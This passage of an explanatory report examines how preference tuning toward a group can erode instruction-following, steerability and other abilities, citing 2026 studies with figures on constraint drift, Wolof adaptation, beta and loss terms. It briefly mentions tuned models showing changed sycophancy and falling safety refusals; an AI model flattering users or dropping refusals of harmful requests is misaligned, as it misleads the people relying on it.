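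A group that likes brief answers may prefer a short response even to a prompt that asks for detail. Liu and Yan (2026), in *When Scores Conflict with Preferences*, study "conflict pairs", in which the chosen response does worse than the rejected one on a separate criterion, such as length or correctness. These pairs push the model away from the criterion, and the remaining pairs push it back. If the first push is stronger, the result is "constraint drift". To predict it before training, they use the ratio

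$$\rho=\frac{\text{total advantage of chosen responses in the other pairs}}{\text{total disadvantage of chosen responses in conflict pairs}}$$

For a yes-or-no criterion, this is the number of pairs in which only the chosen response meets the criterion, divided by the number in which only the rejected response does. Suppose that in a group's preference data, only the chosen response keeps a word limit in 30 pairs, and only the rejected response keeps it in 60. The ratio is 0.5, which is below 1, so the model should get worse at keeping word limits.

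Liu and Yan trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on six datasets, using LoRA and a beta of 0.1. The ratio correctly predicted drift on five datasets and no drift on the sixth. In one dataset of school mathematics problems, the preferred solution was the one with the more detailed explanation, but in 71% of pairs that solution was wrong and the other was right. DPO raised the average weight on wrong answers from 36.3% to 42.2%. Another table in the paper gives the increase as 12.9 points instead of 5.9, apparently for the same setting.

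These figures come from the relative probabilities of the two recorded responses, so they don't measure how often the trained model would write a wrong answer. None of the datasets represents a particular group's preferences, but a developer could calculate the same ratio for a group's preference pairs by running IFEval-style checks on both responses.

A preference can weaken instruction-following even if none of the training pairs conflicts with an instruction. If long answers appear only as rejected responses, the model may avoid them even when a user asks for one. In *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this idea with exact instructions. They collected near misses from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, such as an answer with three bullet points when the prompt specified two, and trained the model to prefer corrected versions. On Multi-IF, which tests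 exact instructions over several turns, the first-turn score rose from 85.7 to 87.2, but the third-turn score fell from 69.5 to 66.1.

They then added 282 pairs to the original 1,443. Each added pair had a new prompt that asked for what the near miss had done, so the chosen and rejected labels were reversed. The third-turn score rose to 70.5. The same training raised the average IFEval score by 2.9 points over DPO without the reversed pairs, but a check with three random seeds found a gain of only about 1 point. For a group that likes brevity, the equivalent would be adding prompts that ask for detail, with the long response as the chosen one, but Wang and colleagues tested only general instructions.

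### Abilities that training leaves without practice

A model can also lose abilities that its new training data rarely uses. In *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models*, for example, Lecorvé, Charlet and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3 models Wolof, a language spoken mostly in Senegal. They first used SFT on 446,000 examples, most in Wolof. They then tried DPO on about 234,000 general-purpose preference pairs, none in Wolof, and also tried averaging the trained weights with the original ones.

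Each cell in the table gives the score for instruction-following, then the score for understanding Wolof. The instruction-following score is an average over four tests, including IFBench and English and French versions of IFEval. A score of 0 is equivalent to random answers, and 1 is the maximum.

| Training | 14 billion parameters | 8 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 / 0.10 | 0.63 / 0.07 | 0.59 / 0.07 |
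| SFT | 0.41 / 0.29 | 0.40 / 0.28 | 0.32 / 0.25 |
| SFT, then DPO | 0.47 / 0.31 | 0.52 / 0.32 | 0.49 / 0.30 |
| SFT, then averaging | 0.57 / 0.36 | 0.54 / 0.31 | 0.14 / −3.49 |
| SFT, DPO and averaging | 0.58 / 0.36 | 0.57 / 0.33 | 0.16 / −3.47 |

SFT greatly reduced instruction-following even though much of the Wolof data consisted of translated general instructions. Training on examples of a specific skill doesn't always preserve it either. The data included about 44,000 examples of calling software tools, yet the largest model's tool-calling score fell from 0.70 to 0.35. The models called tools too often, probably because the researchers had kept only the public examples that required a call.

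Learning a language changes a model far more than learning a group's preferences, so these losses are probably larger than a few thousand preference pairs would cause. *DRIFTLENS*, which repaired instruction-following by adding general pairs, is closer in scale, but it studied resistance to personal details rather than a group's preferences.

### Losing the ability to take the other side

Training toward one group may also make a model worse at following explicit requests to answer as someone else. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested for this loss of steerability in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, using multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions. Each question has two reasonable answers from opposite ends of a cultural dimension, such as individualism and collectivism. They trained models toward one end, then asked them to answer new questions from each end in turn. They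 counted a question as steerable only if the model followed both requests.

GPT-4.1 mini models trained with DPO chose the trained side by default almost every time, whatever the value of beta. But more than 80% of questions remained steerable at a beta of 2, compared with fewer than 25% at 0.05. (The paper reports the reciprocal of beta.) SFT on Llama 3.1 reduced steerability from 88% to 0.9%.

The loss was smaller when the SFT models answered in their own words. Their agreement with a request for the opposing side fell from 6.3 to 5.1 on a seven-point scale where 4 is neutral. They could still argue for that side but no longer picked its option from a list.

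Dierking and colleagues also trained on Pew survey questions that divide very liberal Democrats from very conservative Republicans, and atheists from Protestants. This is a direct test on groups, but they used only SFT. Steerability fell from 46% to 31% on politics and from 42% to 32% on religion, though the religion test had only 50 questions.

In the cultural experiments, the models also became worse at recognising which answer belonged to which side. Further training on recognition questions alone brought steerability back to 95% and left the default mostly unchanged. But on the political questions, recognition improved from 13% to 33% while steerability fell, so failure to recognise the other side can't explain that loss. Recognition training still raised political steerability to 66%.

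### Style that the judge mistakes for quality

Some apparent changes in ability come from how ability is measured. Preference pairs can favour longer responses. In the HelpSteer2 data that Liu and Yan used, the longer response was rated more helpful in 57% of pairs. DPO on these pairs can make a model wordier, and a judge that is biased toward long answers will then report an improvement. This is the reverse of the apparent loss described earlier for terse experts.

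Small changes in response length may not matter much. Liu and Yan's method reduced the drift in average length from 59 characters under ordinary DPO to 19, on responses averaging about 1,200 characters. When a model judge compared responses from the two methods, 75.5% of the comparisons were ties. A group's preferred style could involve much larger changes in length.

In Ji and colleagues' experiment with roles in the prompt, longer answers accounted for part of the gain in judged quality, but not for the drop in compliance with constraints that a program checked.

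### Higher beta and fewer steps

A higher beta restrains the model, but it doesn't make every training step smaller. With beta at 0.5 instead of 0.1, the gradient from a preference pair is five times as strong at the start, but only about one-nineteenth as strong once the gap between the log-ratios reaches 12.

A higher beta also weakens the trained preference. In the earlier example of a 60:40 split, training can multiply the odds of the majority's response by up to about 58 at a beta of 0.1, but only by up to 2.25 at a beta of 0.5. The weaker preference may be an advantage if the minority's view matters. Dierking and colleagues' DPO models kept their trained default even at a beta of 2, but the questions had only two possible answers and all the labels agreed. Most of the group experiments used a beta of 0.1 and did not compare other values.

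A higher beta doesn't prevent displacement, because it restrains the gap between the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers, not each probability separately. In Dierking and colleagues' experiments with reinforcement learning, the loss of steerability in written answers also depended on how long training lasted, and stronger restraint did not reduce it.

Stopping earlier can preserve more of the original behaviour. After 48 updates, the Llama models that Dierking and colleagues trained with SFT showed 73% of the shift in written answers measured after 1,314 updates, but only about a quarter of the drop in agreement with requests for the opposing side. However, their multiple-choice steerability had already fallen to 27%. Törnberg and colleagues, who used real parties' preferences, found a clear drawback to weaker training, which left the Democratic and Republican copies of two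 models barely different.

### Adapters and an added likelihood term

A developer can switch off an adapter for other users, but the group's own users may still get a less capable model. Liu and Yan found drift when training with LoRA, and the August study of American groups found changes in sycophancy with it. Neither study compared LoRA with training all the weights. Lecorvé and colleagues avoided LoRA because they considered it less suitable for adding a language, but a model probably has less to learn when adapting to a group's preferences.

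To counter displacement directly, a developer can add an SFT term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}-\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength of the extra term. In the example from the first section, DPO gave the same loss of 0.263 whether the chosen response's log-probability rose to −48 or fell to −55. With $\alpha$ at 0.01, the total losses are 0.743 and 0.813, so training now favours keeping the chosen response probable.

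In Razin and colleagues' safety experiment, this term prevented the drop in refusals. When a model is tuned toward a group's preferences, the term will probably also make it copy the style of the chosen responses. SFT had this effect in the August study, making replies less hedged in every comparison, but the study did not test the combined loss.

### Removing or reweighting pairs

Razin and colleagues got more refusals by training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores than by adding the SFT term. Such filtering would be a problem for a small group, since it would cut 2,000 pairs to 100.

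Removing conflict pairs can also discard most of the preference. On four of Liu and Yan's datasets, it kept only 7% to 41% of the gain that ordinary DPO made in preferring the chosen responses. Giving conflict pairs less weight kept much more. On HelpSteer2, an average weight of 0.7 eliminated the drift toward longer responses and kept about 95% of the gain. On the mathematics data, a weight of 0.3 left a small drift and kept about 71%. But if a group prefers short responses, reducing the weight of pairs with short chosen responses would weaken the preference the developer wanted to teach. It would make more sense to reduce the weight only where the prompt asks for a long answer.

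### General-purpose pairs and weight averaging

General-purpose pairs give the model practice at ordinary requests. In the Wolof models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, DPO on such pairs recovered about a quarter to two thirds of the instruction-following lost in SFT, and understanding of Wolof improved slightly. A group's preference might survive less well than Wolof did, because general pairs may well reward the majority's taste, whereas they rarely reward using less Wolof. In *DRIFTLENS*, a larger share of general pairs slightly weakened what two of the three models had learned. Targeted additions, such as Wang and colleagues' reversed pairs or Dierking and colleagues' recognition questions, may interfere less because they teach the model when to apply a preference.

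Weight averaging needs no further training. Lecorvé and colleagues combined 40% of the original weights with 60% of the SFT model's. For the 14-billion-parameter model, this recovered more instruction-following than DPO did and also improved the model's Wolof. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the averaged model was useless at both tasks. They had tuned their settings on the 8-billion-parameter model and suggest that other sizes need different ones.

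For a group's LoRA adapter, averaging with the original model amounts to multiplying the adapter by a fraction $\lambda$:

$$(1-\lambda)W+\lambda(W+BA)=W+\lambda BA$$

A developer could therefore train once, try several values of $\lambda$, and measure the IFEval score and fit to the group at each. A smaller value should make the model behave more like the original, but the Wolof results show that the effect of a blend can be hard to predict.
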